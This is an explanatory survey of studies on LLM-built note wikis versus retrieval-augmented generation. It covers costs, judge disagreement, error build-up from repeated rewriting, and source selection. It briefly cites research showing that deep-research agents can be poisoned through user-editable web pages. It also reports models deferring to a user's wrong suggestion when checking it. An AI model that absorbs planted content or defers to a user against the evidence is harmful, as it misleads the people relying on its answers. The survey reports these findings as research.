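Cochran's second prediction was that RAG would do at least as well as the wiki on questions such as what the confidence interval was in a particular drug trial. Answers were scored on groundedness, which is how well their claims trace back to source material. RAG scored 0.67 points higher on average, which met the prediction, but there were only three questions and the judges' scores conflicted. RAG led by 2 points in GPT-5.4's scores, while the wiki led by 0.67 in Gemini's.

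In a later analysis, Claude split the answers into 466 claims, and GPT-5.4 checked each claim that had a citation against the text it cited. The first version of the paper reported a large advantage for the wiki, with full support for 40% of its cited claims and 19% of RAG's. But because of a programming error, GPT-5.4 received only the first 1,500 characters of each cited passage, which shortened nearly all of RAG's passages and none of the wiki's. With the full text, the figures became 54% for RAG and 42% for the wiki, and Cochran withdrew his earlier conclusion.

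The error was discovered because he had two people label a sample of 100 claims, 50 from each system. Both found support for 78% of RAG's claims. For the wiki, one found support for 78% and the other for 86%. These figures don't show an advantage for either system.

They also leave out the errors a model makes when writing a note. RAG's citations lead to passages from the papers, while the wiki's citations lead mostly to its own pages. If Claude misread a paper while writing a page, an answer that repeated the mistake would count as supported.

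Notes can beat ordinary RAG on this kind of question if they are detailed enough. *RAG Deserves an Index* (Wild, Takahashi and Uraki, 2026) used transcripts of 500 broadcast interviews, which makes it the closest of these studies to an agent that takes notes on videos. The model Kimi K2.6 turned the transcripts into nearly 70,000 short claims, about 140 per interview, each with its speaker and a word-for-word quotation. On 499 questions, a model that read the best-matching claims got 85.2% right, while the best result from chunks of transcript was 72.5%.

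The claims probably help because speech depends so much on context. If a guest says "he told me it would be ready by then", the reader has to work out who "he" is and what would be ready, while a good claim includes both. When the model was given more of the raw transcript, its accuracy on chunks that contained the answer fell from 81% to 73%.

A more elaborate RAG system got 88.0% correct, which wasn't statistically significantly different from the result for the claims. It adds a short explanation to every chunk before storing it, and re-sorts the search results. Wild and colleagues argue that it succeeds because those explanations are a kind of note.

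The wikis that Huerta tested did far worse than the originals on questions about single facts, but those wikis kept at most about a third of the text. Wild's claims contained the evidence needed to answer at least 98% of the questions. A wiki page that condenses an interview into ten sentences will probably perform more like Huerta's wikis than like Wild's 140 claims.

### Whether the notes pay for themselves

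The cost argument rests on a simple calculation:

questions needed to break even = extra cost of building the notes / saving on each question

In Cochran's experiment, the wiki agent used about 127,000 tokens per question, roughly 21 times as many as RAG's 6,000, so the gap in total tokens grew with each question. The wiki agent also took 101 seconds to answer on average, compared with 15 for RAG. Splitting the questions raised RAG's use to about 38,000 tokens, still less than a third of the wiki agent's.

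Building the wiki took 905 million tokens, while preparing the papers for RAG took 1.4 million. Most of the 905 million came from rereading text the provider had saved, which it bills at about a tenth of the normal rate. After Cochran adjusted for this lower rate, the wiki still took roughly 100 times as many tokens.

Wild's claims take many tokens to prepare but save tokens on every question. Processing all 500 interviews with Kimi took 26.3 million tokens, or about $32. Each question then took about 2,200 tokens, compared with 47,700 for the elaborate RAG system that matched the claims on accuracy. At that rate, the savings make up for the preparation after about 580 questions. Compared with the best ordinary chunks, which took 16,300 tokens per question and gave worse answers, the break-even point is nearly 1,900 questions. Both break-even estimates are rough because token prices differ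 between models.

A company's help desk might receive 580 questions in a day, but one person asking five a day would take about four months to ask that many, and would be adding sources all that time. Wild and colleagues accept that preparing notes may never be worthwhile for a collection that is small, changes quickly or gets few questions, which describes many personal wikis. Their estimate also leaves out the owner's work, which the R&D World writer found fairly light and Newton found more or less constant.

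### How far to trust the judges

Most of these results depend on one model scoring another's answers. Cochran used a rank correlation to measure how closely his two judges agreed. It is 1 when both put the answers in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.81 for connecting papers, 0.65 for organisation, 0.41 for noticing conflicts between papers and 0.04 for groundedness.

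The judges agree so little that the choice of judge can determine which system scores higher. Across all 13 questions, GPT-5.4 rated RAG as better grounded, and Gemini rated the wiki higher. On one single-fact question, GPT-5.4 gave RAG 9 for groundedness and the wiki 6, while Gemini gave RAG 4 and the wiki 10.

This weakens Wright's finding that 98% of the wiki's answers were grounded, compared with 81% of RAG's, since GPT-5 mini was the only judge. It counted an answer as grounded if every claim came from the text given to the model. A model given all the relevant pages passes this test more easily than one given five chunks, even if both write the same true sentence. Wright notes that RAG had found relevant material for nine of its 11 ungrounded answers, and suggests that fragments of text make a model more likely to invent the rest. The difference in how much text each model received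 could also explain these ungrounded answers.

Another weakness of Wild's study is that Kimi K2.6 both wrote the claims and graded the answers. The researchers say their accuracy results are preliminary until people and a different model have checked the grades.

Judges seem more dependable when the task is narrow. Cochran's judges agreed most on the criterion that tells them to look for evidence from at least two papers, which they can more or less count. Huerta's judge, which graded short factual answers, also agreed closely with a human expert. But a judge can give the same verdicts repeatedly and still be wrong. When Cochran reran GPT-5.4's citation check on unchanged text, it repeated 86% to 90% of its verdicts, yet its first set had matched the human annotators on only about half of the sample. Even with the full passages, it matched them on 65% to 69%, while the two annotators agreed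 with each other on 94%.

### Why the studies reach different verdicts

The studies use "wiki" and "RAG" for quite different systems:

| Study | How the notes reached the model | What they competed with | Which gave better answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran | An agent chose which pages to open | One search, five passages | Wiki for connections, unclear for single facts |
| Zhang | Software retrieved pages | Keyword search | Wiki |
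| Wright | The same pages for every question | Five of 21 chunks | Wiki |
| Wild and colleagues | Software retrieved single claims | Basic and elaborate RAG | Claims beat basic RAG and tied with the best |
| Huerta | The whole wiki in the context window | Five passages, or all the documents | Both alternatives beat the first wikis |

How the notes reach the model explains much of the disagreement about how much text it must process. An agent that browses must reprocess its instructions, the list of pages and everything it has opened so far at each step. When software looks up the pages or claims, the model reads them only once, so Zhang's wiki needed only a fraction of the text that RAG did. Karpathy's design relies on browsing, so Cochran's token counts are the better guide to it. Wild and colleagues also warn that their claims did not automatically keep their advantage when an agent did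 the searching.

A small wiki can avoid searching. Wright's had 12 pages, few enough to supply the relevant ones every time. A wiki with hundreds of pages needs a search to choose among them, and that search can fail in the same ways as RAG. In Huerta's larger test, the search missed the right document for about 12% of the questions.

The strength of the competing RAG system matters at least as much. Cochran and Wild both found a large lead over a basic RAG system, but a better one removed most or all of that lead. Zhang and Wright each tested only one RAG system, so their results can't show how much of the wiki's lead would remain against a stronger one.

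### When to reopen the source

Notes are most useful for recurring questions that involve several sources, such as how a group of papers relate to one another or how a news story developed. If such a question comes up only occasionally, an agent can split it into smaller questions and search the originals, which gives nearly the same quality without a wiki to maintain. Detailed notes are also a good starting point for interviews and other recorded speech, provided each note keeps the speaker's name and exact words.

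The agent should go back to the source for exact figures, quotations and the conditions attached to a finding. GPT-5.4's comments on Cochran's answers mention six times that the wiki paraphrased or lost precision. One wiki answer also gave a p-value, a measure of statistical significance, as 0.057 where the cited text had 0.066. Answers can still be wrong when the agent has the original passage. One RAG answer reversed its source's claim about a defence against privacy attacks, so the agent also needs to compare its finished sentence with the passage.

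The agent should also reopen the source when the wiki has no answer, because the note may have left the fact out. It rarely needs the whole book. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) found that loading entire documents cost about 12 cents per question, while RAG cost less than half a cent, excluding search. A note that records the page number or timestamp lets the agent open only the part it needs.

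## How errors spread when notes are rewritten and reused

An agent that adds a new book to its wiki rarely rereads the old ones. It opens an existing page, reads the new source, and rewrites the page using both. An error in an early note can therefore pass into every later version, and each rewrite can add new errors. In Karpathy's design, one new source can change 10 or 15 pages.

### Why notes might get worse with use

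The argument that this process harms a knowledge base has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each rewrite loses or alters something.
2. Later rewrites start from earlier notes and not from the sources.
3. Nothing restores what an earlier rewrite lost.
4. Therefore notes get worse the more an agent updates them.

An agent can rewrite a page without losing anything, since it may change only one sentence or even correct a mistake. It also doesn't have to start from earlier notes, and Huerta's method compiled each new wiki from the original documents. Karpathy's agent keeps the raw sources and can reopen them to recover lost details. However, something has to prompt it to look, and a page reads just as well after losing a qualification.

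Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a page can lose details from old sources while gaining more from new ones. Whether the page gets better or worse overall depends on how much it loses, which experiments would need to measure.

### How small losses add up

Suppose a page warns against restarting a database during a backup, but only for version 12. Suppose also that each rewrite has a 98% chance of keeping the words "only for version 12". If that chance is the same every time and doesn't depend on earlier rewrites, then:

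chance of surviving n rewrites = 0.98ⁿ

The qualification has an 82% chance of surviving 10 rewrites, a 36% chance of surviving 50 and a 13% chance of surviving 100. These chances depend heavily on the loss rate. An agent that lost the qualification only once in 500 rewrites would have a 90% chance of keeping it through 50.

Most pages in a personal wiki won't reach 50 rewrites. At Karpathy's rate, 100 sources would cause 1,000 to 1,500 page updates. If these were spread evenly over 300 pages, each page would get three to five, and the qualification would still have at least a 90% chance of surviving. But an overview or a page on a central concept may change with nearly every source, so the pages people are likely to open most would lose the most.

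The formula also assumes that every qualification has the same chance of surviving a rewrite, which is unlikely. Suppose half of them survive each rewrite with probability 0.999 and half with probability 0.961. The average for the first rewrite is still 98%, but 54% of the qualifications would survive 50 rewrites instead of 36%, because those left after the early losses are mostly the sturdier ones. Losses may also come in clusters. An agent that shortens a page might cut all its qualifications at once, so some pages would lose nearly all of them while others stay intact.

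### Repeated editing and retelling

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured such losses on real documents, including accounts, recipes, subtitles and computer code. They gave models pairs of edits in which the second should undo the first. For example, a model split a charity's accounts into files by type of expense, then merged them back into one list in date order. The researchers repeated this for ten round trips, or 20 edits, and scored how much of the original content remained correct.

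The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost about 25% on average, and all 19 models lost about 50% on average. Results varied greatly by type of document. Most models handled Python code without loss, but even Gemini, the best model, scored 98% or more in only 11 of the 52 fields.

The simple formula overestimates the losses in these results. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% after one round trip. If it had kept losing content at that rate, it would have scored 56% after ten round trips and 5% after fifty, but it scored 71.5% and 59%. The losses continued but slowed, possibly because the fragile parts of a document went first. The edits also repeated, which may have contributed to the slowdown.

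About 80% of the total damage came from large failures, in which a model lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single round trip. In many other round trips, the models made almost no errors. Roughly half the runs by the three best models had no large failure in 20 edits, so someone who checks a few updates and finds no errors may still have a badly damaged page elsewhere.

GPT-5.4 kept 91% of the content of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 60% at 10,000 tokens, and Newton's 12,000-word page on Meta is longer than that. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the leading models mostly left it in place but introduced errors, which are harder to spot. The four models tested did slightly worse when they edited with file and code tools, as wiki agents do, although the tools were basic.

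The 25% is not a forecast for an ordinary wiki, because the researchers chose demanding edits that reorganised whole documents. Microsoft, where they work, has since stressed that the aim was to develop ways of evaluating long tasks. Models are also improving quickly. The version of GPT-4o tested scored 14.7%, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5% on the same test.

Retelling a text can change it much more. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), small models translated short English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrecked a £50,000 car. After ten round trips through Thai, a bus had been fined $50,000. After 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for being hit by a large rock. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on news articles fell more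 than four times as fast through Thai as through French. A lower temperature and stricter instructions reduced the damage. The models were weak by today's standards, and translating a text distorts it more than revising it in one language, so the study is more useful for showing how errors accumulate than for predicting how fast.

The changes also tend to go in particular directions. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) tracked the length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity of texts passed along a chain of models, each rewriting what it received. The texts drifted towards certain values, called attractors, and this tendency was stronger for toxicity than for length. This is another reason to doubt that the changes in each rewrite are independent. If a model favours confident general statements, as Peters and Chin-Yee found for summaries of research, its rewrites will keep removing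 the same sort of qualification and seldom restore it.

### A drift measure and the missing "not"

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a number for detecting when notes are drifting, as part of a design called the Stability and Safety-Governed Memory framework (SSGM). In the paper's example of drift, a user says he likes mildly spicy food. After several rewrites, the agent's memory records that he loves very spicy food, and the agent recommends wings made with one of the world's hottest peppers.

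The measure uses an embedding model, as RAG does:

drift = 1 − similarity(vector of the current notes, vector of the true record)

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. In practice, an unaltered log of the agent's original observations substitutes for the true record.

The drift measure can give a dangerous rewrite a much lower score than a faithful one. The original database warning is "Do not restart the database during a backup if you are running version 12." This rough calculation uses a vector that counts the words in each sentence. A rewrite that drops "not" keeps 13 of the original's 14 different words, so its similarity is 13/√(14 × 13), or 0.96, and its drift is only 0.04. A faithful paraphrase is "On version 12, wait until backups finish before restarting the database." It has 11 words and shares four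 with the original, so its similarity is 4/√(14 × 11), or 0.32, and its drift is 0.68.

A real embedding model represents meaning better than word counts do, and would put the paraphrase much closer to the original. But it also gives similar vectors to sentences on the same subject, including two opposite instructions about restarting a database. One missing word would barely change the vector for a whole wiki. Laban and colleagues tried general measures of similarity on their edited documents, and none explained more than 25% of the variation in the detailed scores. Embedding similarity could still catch a page that has drifted off topic.

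SSGM's main remedy, which doesn't depend on this measure, is for the agent to keep the original records unchanged and periodically correct its notes against them. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, T rewrites can add up to T × ε. Correcting the notes every N rewrites limits the total to about N × ε, however long the agent runs. In the earlier example, if the agent restored lost qualifications every ten rewrites, the chance of keeping one would never fall below 82%.

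The proof assumes that the correction works, which is the difficult part. Lam and colleagues present SSGM as a conceptual framework whose hypotheses still need testing. They also point out that a strict consistency check could block a legitimate change, such as a user's new address. In a knowledge base, the same check could block an update when a new edition of a textbook reverses an old recommendation.

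### Lessons that help at first and then do harm

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of repeated rewriting. (This is Dylan Zhang, not Bailing Zhang, who wrote the study of university policies.) The test concerns notes on an agent's own past tasks, not on books or videos. The agent condenses raw records of what it did and what happened into general lessons, then rewrites the lessons as more records arrive, which is a form of consolidation.

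The tasks included science experiments in a text-based world, shopping on a simulated website, and ARC-AGI puzzles, where the solver works out from a few examples how one grid of coloured squares turns into another. In the science world, the notes were most useful after about 20 steps. They then became less useful until step 100, and sometimes the agent did worse than it would have without notes. On the shopping site, the success rate was 64% with notes on 8 examples and 20% with notes on 128, the same as with no notes.

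The researchers then removed a possible excuse, which is that the agent had learned from bad examples. They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved without notes, and gave it the correct solutions to write lessons from. One version wrote its notes from all the solutions in a single pass, and the other updated them after each puzzle. When the researchers repeated the experiment ten times, GPT-5.4 solved an average of 70.0% of the puzzles with the single-pass notes and 55.8% with the stream of updates. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate in the original experiment and its main text gives 54% as the success rate, so the repeated runs are a better guide.)

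Results were similar on a larger set of 33 puzzles. Without notes, GPT-5.4 solved 58.5% of them on an average attempt. With notes, it solved 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. The number of puzzles it solved at least once in ten attempts fell from 33 to 22 and then to 20. The researchers had chosen these puzzles because GPT-5.4 did well on them without notes, which may have inflated the 58.5%, but that can't explain the drop of nearly 17 points between the first round and the tenth.

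Stronger agents don't escape the problem entirely. Zhang and colleagues also let a coding agent manage its own notes, with freedom to inspect, revise and delete them, and tested it on 50 puzzles:

| Model | Solved without notes | Best result with notes | Solved after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

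The paper's caption says every model fell to or below its score without notes, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its own. The differences are also small, since each puzzle is worth two points. GPT-5.5's best result was one puzzle better than its result without notes. Measuring the decline from the highest of several noisy scores also makes it look larger than it is. The table supports the weaker claim that all four models finished below their best scores and two finished below their scores without notes.

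### Why raw records did better

GPT-5.4 solved more new puzzles when it read raw records of correct solutions before each one than when it used lessons consolidated from the same solutions. Over ten runs, it solved 38.6% without any memory and 76.6% with the raw records, and the score with raw records didn't decline as they accumulated. With the consolidated lessons, it solved only 43.2%.

The researchers then changed what the agent could do when it updated its lessons after every puzzle:

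| What the agent could do | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and edit lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, with the earlier ones visible | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records | 76.6% |

Banning edits but still allowing deletions raised the score by about 21 points. Among agents that could only add lessons, hiding earlier lessons raised it by 20 points. The paper identifies editing as the most damaging step, but by these figures the influence of earlier lessons on new ones did about as much harm. The first condensing seems to have done little harm, with a score of 70.0% compared with 70.4% for raw records written in plain language instead of code.

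Hiding the earlier lessons from the agent is impractical because it then fills its memory with duplicates. Updating in larger batches is more practical. Agents that updated their lessons after every 32 puzzles scored 59.0%, compared with 43.2% for those that updated after each one. Context length doesn't explain the decline, because padding the context to about 790,000 tokens lowered scores by less than four points.

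When rewriting their lessons, agents merged tasks that only looked alike and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. An agent that had learned to pick up an object and put it somewhere might apply this to a task where it had to clean the object first. Some lessons became useless, such as one explaining that building an electrical circuit doesn't help to make s'mores. An automatic search for better instructions raised a score that had collapsed from 47.9% to 66.3%, but those instructions had the model treat its notes as tentative and ignore them if they conflicted with its own reasoning.

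### Errors that return after a note is deleted

The simplest way for an error to spread is reuse, when an agent rereads a faulty note and repeats the error. Deleting the note stops this. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a more persistent form, which it calls error reproduction. A faulty note influences what the agent does, the agent stores a record of its actions, and it later writes a new note based on that record. The new note can contain the old error even if somebody has deleted the original note.

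When an agent writes one wiki page from another, it can copy errors. If a page on backups wrongly warns against restarting any version of a database, a later page comparing databases may repeat the warning. Correcting the backups page won't change the comparison page, and the agent can bring the error back if it later updates the backups page from the comparison.

In Wang and colleagues' solution, Anti-Persistence, the agent keeps the raw records but uses any advice it writes for only one task, then deletes it. Before a task, the agent retrieves records of similar tasks and chooses how to use them, based on what worked for similar tasks before. It can read them as they are, extract successful actions, draw up a plan, or list mistakes to avoid.

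The experiments again used notes on past tasks. Over nine combinations of three models and three simulated environments, Anti-Persistence had an average success rate of 59.9%. Agents that kept only raw records reached 53.5%, those that kept only lessons 49.0%, and those that kept both 49.3%. Anti-Persistence also chooses among several ways of using the records, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deleting the advice. A closer test changed only whether the agent stored the advice or discarded it:

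| Model and task | Advice discarded | Advice stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the advice helped in all four cases, but much more with Llama than with Qwen, the stronger model on these tasks.

The evidence that errors pass from one note to the next is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a note as suspect if the agent did at least five percentage points worse on tasks where it had read the note than on other tasks. In most of the six settings, notes derived from a flagged note were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But the agent may read some notes more often on hard tasks, where it would fail more even if the notes were correct. Wang and colleagues acknowledge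 this, report no group sizes, and warn that nobody has checked these totals against the detailed logs.

A small controlled test also suggests that a wrong note doesn't always do much damage. Qwen attempted 30 tasks involving everyday apps and completed 23% without written advice, 40% with correct advice and 20% with deliberately wrong advice. The drop from 23% to 20% is equivalent to one task. The agent wrote no new notes, so the test covered only immediate reuse.

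Discarding every note has a drawback too, because the agent has to work out reliable knowledge again each time, which is what Karpathy disliked about RAG. Anti-Persistence resembles RAG applied to experience, and it shares RAG's main safeguard, since every answer starts from records that no later summary has altered.

### Answers saved as new pages

Karpathy suggests saving good answers as wiki pages. The agent may then use a saved answer as evidence for its next one, and save that too. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this loop on its own. They started with a store of ten short records about a figure for an invented company, nine of them with one digit wrong. At each step, a model received eight records at random, answered a plain question about the figure, and added its answer to the store, which held 160 records after 150 steps.

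The runs split into two groups instead of declining steadily, as the first premise of the argument would suggest. Of 220 runs, 173 ended with mostly false records, 39 with mostly correct ones, and only 8 in between, so an average over all the runs would describe almost none of them. The more false records a model saw, the more likely it was to copy them, so an early majority of either kind tended to grow. False records took over most often when half the records were false at the start, rather than nine in ten.

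Prior knowledge gives models some protection against repeating errors. In a version with real facts, such as capital cities, when every record the models saw supported a falsehood, they repeated it 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. An agent with notes on an obscure manual has little prior knowledge to protect it.

Corrections worked better when they came earlier. The researchers had a fixed number of correct answers to add to the store. False records took over in 20% of runs when the correct answers came at the start, 33% when they were spread out, 40% when they came at the end and 47% when there were none. Each figure comes from 15 runs, but the order was the same in a repeat with 220. A correct record added to a store of 10 is a much larger share of the evidence than one added to a store of 150.

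Accepting only answers that agreed with the majority of the store's records made matters worse. Every model ended with 99.3% false records because the rule kept out corrections. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) proposes comparing each new record with its source instead. Suppose an agent stores that Alice graduated in 2015 when the conversation gave the date as 2012. Comparing the record with the conversation can catch the error, but filtering by relevance, novelty and recency can't, because the wrong date would rate as highly as the right one.

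Other systems check answers before saving them. *Bidirectional RAG* (Chinthala, 2025) saves an answer only if the retrieved text supports it, its citations are valid and it adds something new. Across four sets of questions, this system stored 140 answers, compared with 500 when it saved everything. This shows that the filter is selective, but not whether the 140 answers were true. *Training the Knowledge Base through Evidence Distillation and Write-Back Enrichment* (2026) keeps its additions in a separate index so that people can inspect or remove them, and warns that errors in them may affect later answers.

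Chen and colleagues deliberately tested an extreme case. Their models never saw a source, nobody deleted anything, and retrieval was random. When they switched to retrieval by similarity, false records took over in fewer runs (down 50 percentage points) if the store began mostly correct, but in more runs (up 7 points) if it began mostly false. A wiki usually has one page on a topic instead of 160 competing records. The closest practical match to their setup is a folder where saved answers pile up beside the page they came from.

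### How far this applies to notes on books

The two main experiments, by Zhang's team and Wang's team, used notes on an agent's own tasks. The main reason not to apply their figures directly to a library of books is that an agent's notes can't change a book. In Wang's experiment, a bad note leads to bad actions, and the agent then learns from the record of those actions. Rereading a book can stop an error from spreading, provided the agent reads the book itself and not another page about it.

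The comparison with having no notes is different too. GPT-5.4 could solve many of the puzzles by reasoning, so misleading lessons could easily leave it worse off than having no notes. But it can't work out an obscure manual's default setting by reasoning, so a patchy note on that manual is probably better than nothing, unless it leads the agent to state a wrong setting confidently when it would otherwise have admitted that it didn't know. On a famous subject, the model already knows a lot, so the comparison is closer to the puzzles.

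The puzzle tests also reward general lessons, because a lesson from one puzzle has to help with another. A note on a book often has to preserve a specific fact instead, and an agent can do that by copying the sentence and its page number, without generalising.

But several causes of the damage don't depend on the kind of source. An agent writing a page about a medical treatment can also merge similar things, drop conditions and build on earlier mistakes. Peters and Chin-Yee found the same loss of conditions in a single summary of a paper, before any rewriting. Laban and colleagues found serious damage from repeated edits to ordinary documents. A wiki's quality will most likely decline more slowly and more unevenly than in the puzzle experiments, mostly on large pages that the agent revises often.

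If that is right, the owner of a wiki can avoid much of the risk without giving up notes. The agent can add a dated entry to a page or delete an outdated one, instead of rewriting the whole page for every source. It can wait for several related sources and process them together. When a central page must be fully rewritten, the agent can work from the source passages, provided the page records where its claims came from. Saved answers can go in a separate folder that the agent may consult for ideas but not cite as evidence. The best time for a person to check a page is soon after the agent creates it, before other pages draw on it.

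## How an agent chooses sources and judges their quality

Even a faithful note repeats its source's mistakes, so someone has to choose what to read and what to believe when sources disagree. In many systems, the agent does much of this itself.

### What a text file shows about its source

Source quality has at least four parts, and an agent that receives only a text file can see some signs of each:

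| Part of quality | What the file may show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise: the author knows the subject | A name, a job title, earlier work | Whether these are genuine |
| Checking: somebody tested the claims before publication | A publisher's name, a peer-review notice, thanks to an editor | How thorough the checking was |
| Currency: the claims still hold | A date, an edition or version number | Whether anything has changed since |
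| Independence: the author didn't take the claims from another source in the collection | References, wording shared with other files | Copying that the author reworded and didn't credit |

An agent can't tell whether a source is independent by reading that file alone, because independence depends on what else is in the collection. The other signs of quality are easy to fake or overlook. Shao (2025) reports in *New sources of inaccuracy?* that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, which answers searches with a written summary, presented an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. A person might have noticed the joke's date or tone.

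A video transcript usually shows even less. A viewer can see the channel's name, the upload date, the references on a slide, a label for paid promotion and perhaps a correction in the comments, but a plain transcript contains only the speech. The agent loses nothing by missing a smart studio or a confident manner, which may win viewers' trust but are poor guides to accuracy. The channel's name and the upload date do matter, and the agent can save both when it downloads the video.

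### How sources get into the collection

When a person supplies the list of sources, the collection reflects what that person already knows and likes. Newton's wiki, for example, starts from his reporting and grows with the stories he picks each morning. Following the references in a good book adds more sources, but mostly ones its author knew and thought worth citing.

A search engine can find sources the owner has never heard of, but it ranks pages higher when their wording matches the query. Iusztin and Bouchard's system does this too when it ranks links by how well they fit the topic. Search may also be narrower than it seems. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that on many subjects, including money, health and shopping, research agents often rely on a small number of pages, all of which the public can write or edit.

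The order of search results also matters. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten models questions about invented people and events, along with a small set of documents to search. The first page of results always had one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one that was neutral. The researchers changed only the order of the right and wrong documents. In nine models, putting the wrong document first raised the rate of wrong answers by between 8 and 66 percentage points. Too many responses from the tenth, Claude Fable 5, were missing to tell whether order affected it. When the models received all the evidence at once, without searching, the researchers detected an order effect in only one model.

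The agents could search or open a document only three times in total per question, so the first page probably mattered more than it would in a long investigation. For some models, also opening the right document was enough to avoid the wrong answer. Claude Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it saw the wrong document first but also opened the right one, while MiniMax M2.5 still gave it in 66% of such trials.

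An agent can also look for gaps in its own notes and search for sources to fill them. It may notice that its wiki mentions a drug without a page on the drug's side effects, but it is much less likely to notice a subject that no note mentions. Its queries tend to use the vocabulary of the notes, so a wiki built from one school of economics will lead it to more writers who use that school's terms.

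Records of earlier searches can also make an agent's later searches worse. Xiao and Yu gave agents a history of ten searches that had followed a dead end. One model, Qwen3-Next, then found a productive line of search in 23.5% of trials, compared with 87% after a neutral history of about the same length. Seven other models dropped by 4 to 17 percentage points. Describing the work in the history as the agent's own or as somebody else's made no detectable difference. A wiki's log of past searches is a similar record, and an agent that rereads it before looking for new sources may keep returning to the same places.

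### Searching for what the notes already say

An agent that already has an answer may look for sources that support it. Xiao and Yu tested this by having a user suggest a wrong answer and ask the agent to check it. The suggestion cut accuracy by 43.5 points in GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 points in GPT-5.6 Sol. It had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

The affected models went wrong at different stages. When Luna had a suggestion to check, its searches found a document against it 55.5 points less often than when it had no suggestion. Qwen3-Next usually found such documents but opened them less often. Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax usually opened them and still gave more wrong answers. Luna may have missed these documents partly because its queries included the suggested name and the keyword search returned documents containing that name. An agent that searches the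 web with a phrase from its own notes could have the same problem.

Telling the agents to look for evidence against their leading answer raised accuracy by 30 points for GLM-5 and 23 points for Qwen3-Next. MiniMax opened more opposing documents but became 10.5 points less accurate.

In these trials, a user gave the wrong answer, and the models may have deferred to the user. When the agents made their own guess before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent. A stored note falls between the two cases, since the agent wrote it but now reads it as an established record. The experiment shows that a prior answer can distort a search, but not how strongly a wiki page would do so.

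Models also tend to show confirmation bias when no user has suggested anything. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on finding a hidden rule about three numbers by proposing examples and being told whether each fitted. The models mostly proposed examples that fitted their current guess, which is a slow way to discover that the guess is too narrow. Prompting them to consider opposites or counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Guessing number rules is very different from choosing books, but a similar prompt is easy to add to a wiki's rules.

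### What persuades a model when sources conflict

When an agent's sources disagree, it has to decide what to write. An early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), collected real web passages on disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer. A model read one passage for "yes" and one for "no", then chose an answer. A passage's win rate was the share of its pairs in which the model's answer agreed with it.

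Relevance to the question had the greatest influence. Win rates rose substantially when the researchers added a sentence stating that the passage was about the question, even though this provided no evidence. Adding scientific references or rewriting the passage in a more neutral tone had little effect or made it less convincing. These models are now old, and they received passages without web addresses or dates, so they had few other signs of quality to use. An agent with a folder of plain text files has similarly little information for judging quality.

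Newer agents also seem to favor text that answers the question directly. *DRNOISE* (2026) gave research agents accurate underlying records and added one plausible document that stated a conflicting answer outright. The agents did not consistently check the records. This matters for an agent that takes notes on business or popular science, because a confidently written article may be much easier to use than the company accounts or trial data behind it.

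### Publisher names

Models answer differently when told where a text came from. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 models pairs of tables that described the same invented person, place or thing but differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. It then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much this changed the probability of each answer. Overall, the models favoured government bodies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

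Preferring some publishers over others can be reasonable, because the publisher's name is some evidence of how carefully somebody checked a text, which the file itself can't show. Models' choices also depend on the subject. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found that models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers and 19% of the time for papers on computer vision.

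An agent can misjudge a source when it gives the name more weight than the content. Khan and colleagues gave models three articles on each of 3,855 news events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names between articles noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, even when those names were on articles from right-leaning outlets. Telling the models not to be biased barely helped and sometimes strengthened the preference.

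Whether a model recognises a publisher can also depend on how the publisher's name is written. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when the service appeared under its full name, and in 53% when it appeared under its social media handle. An agent that files sources by channel handle or abbreviation may therefore judge them differently from one that records full names.

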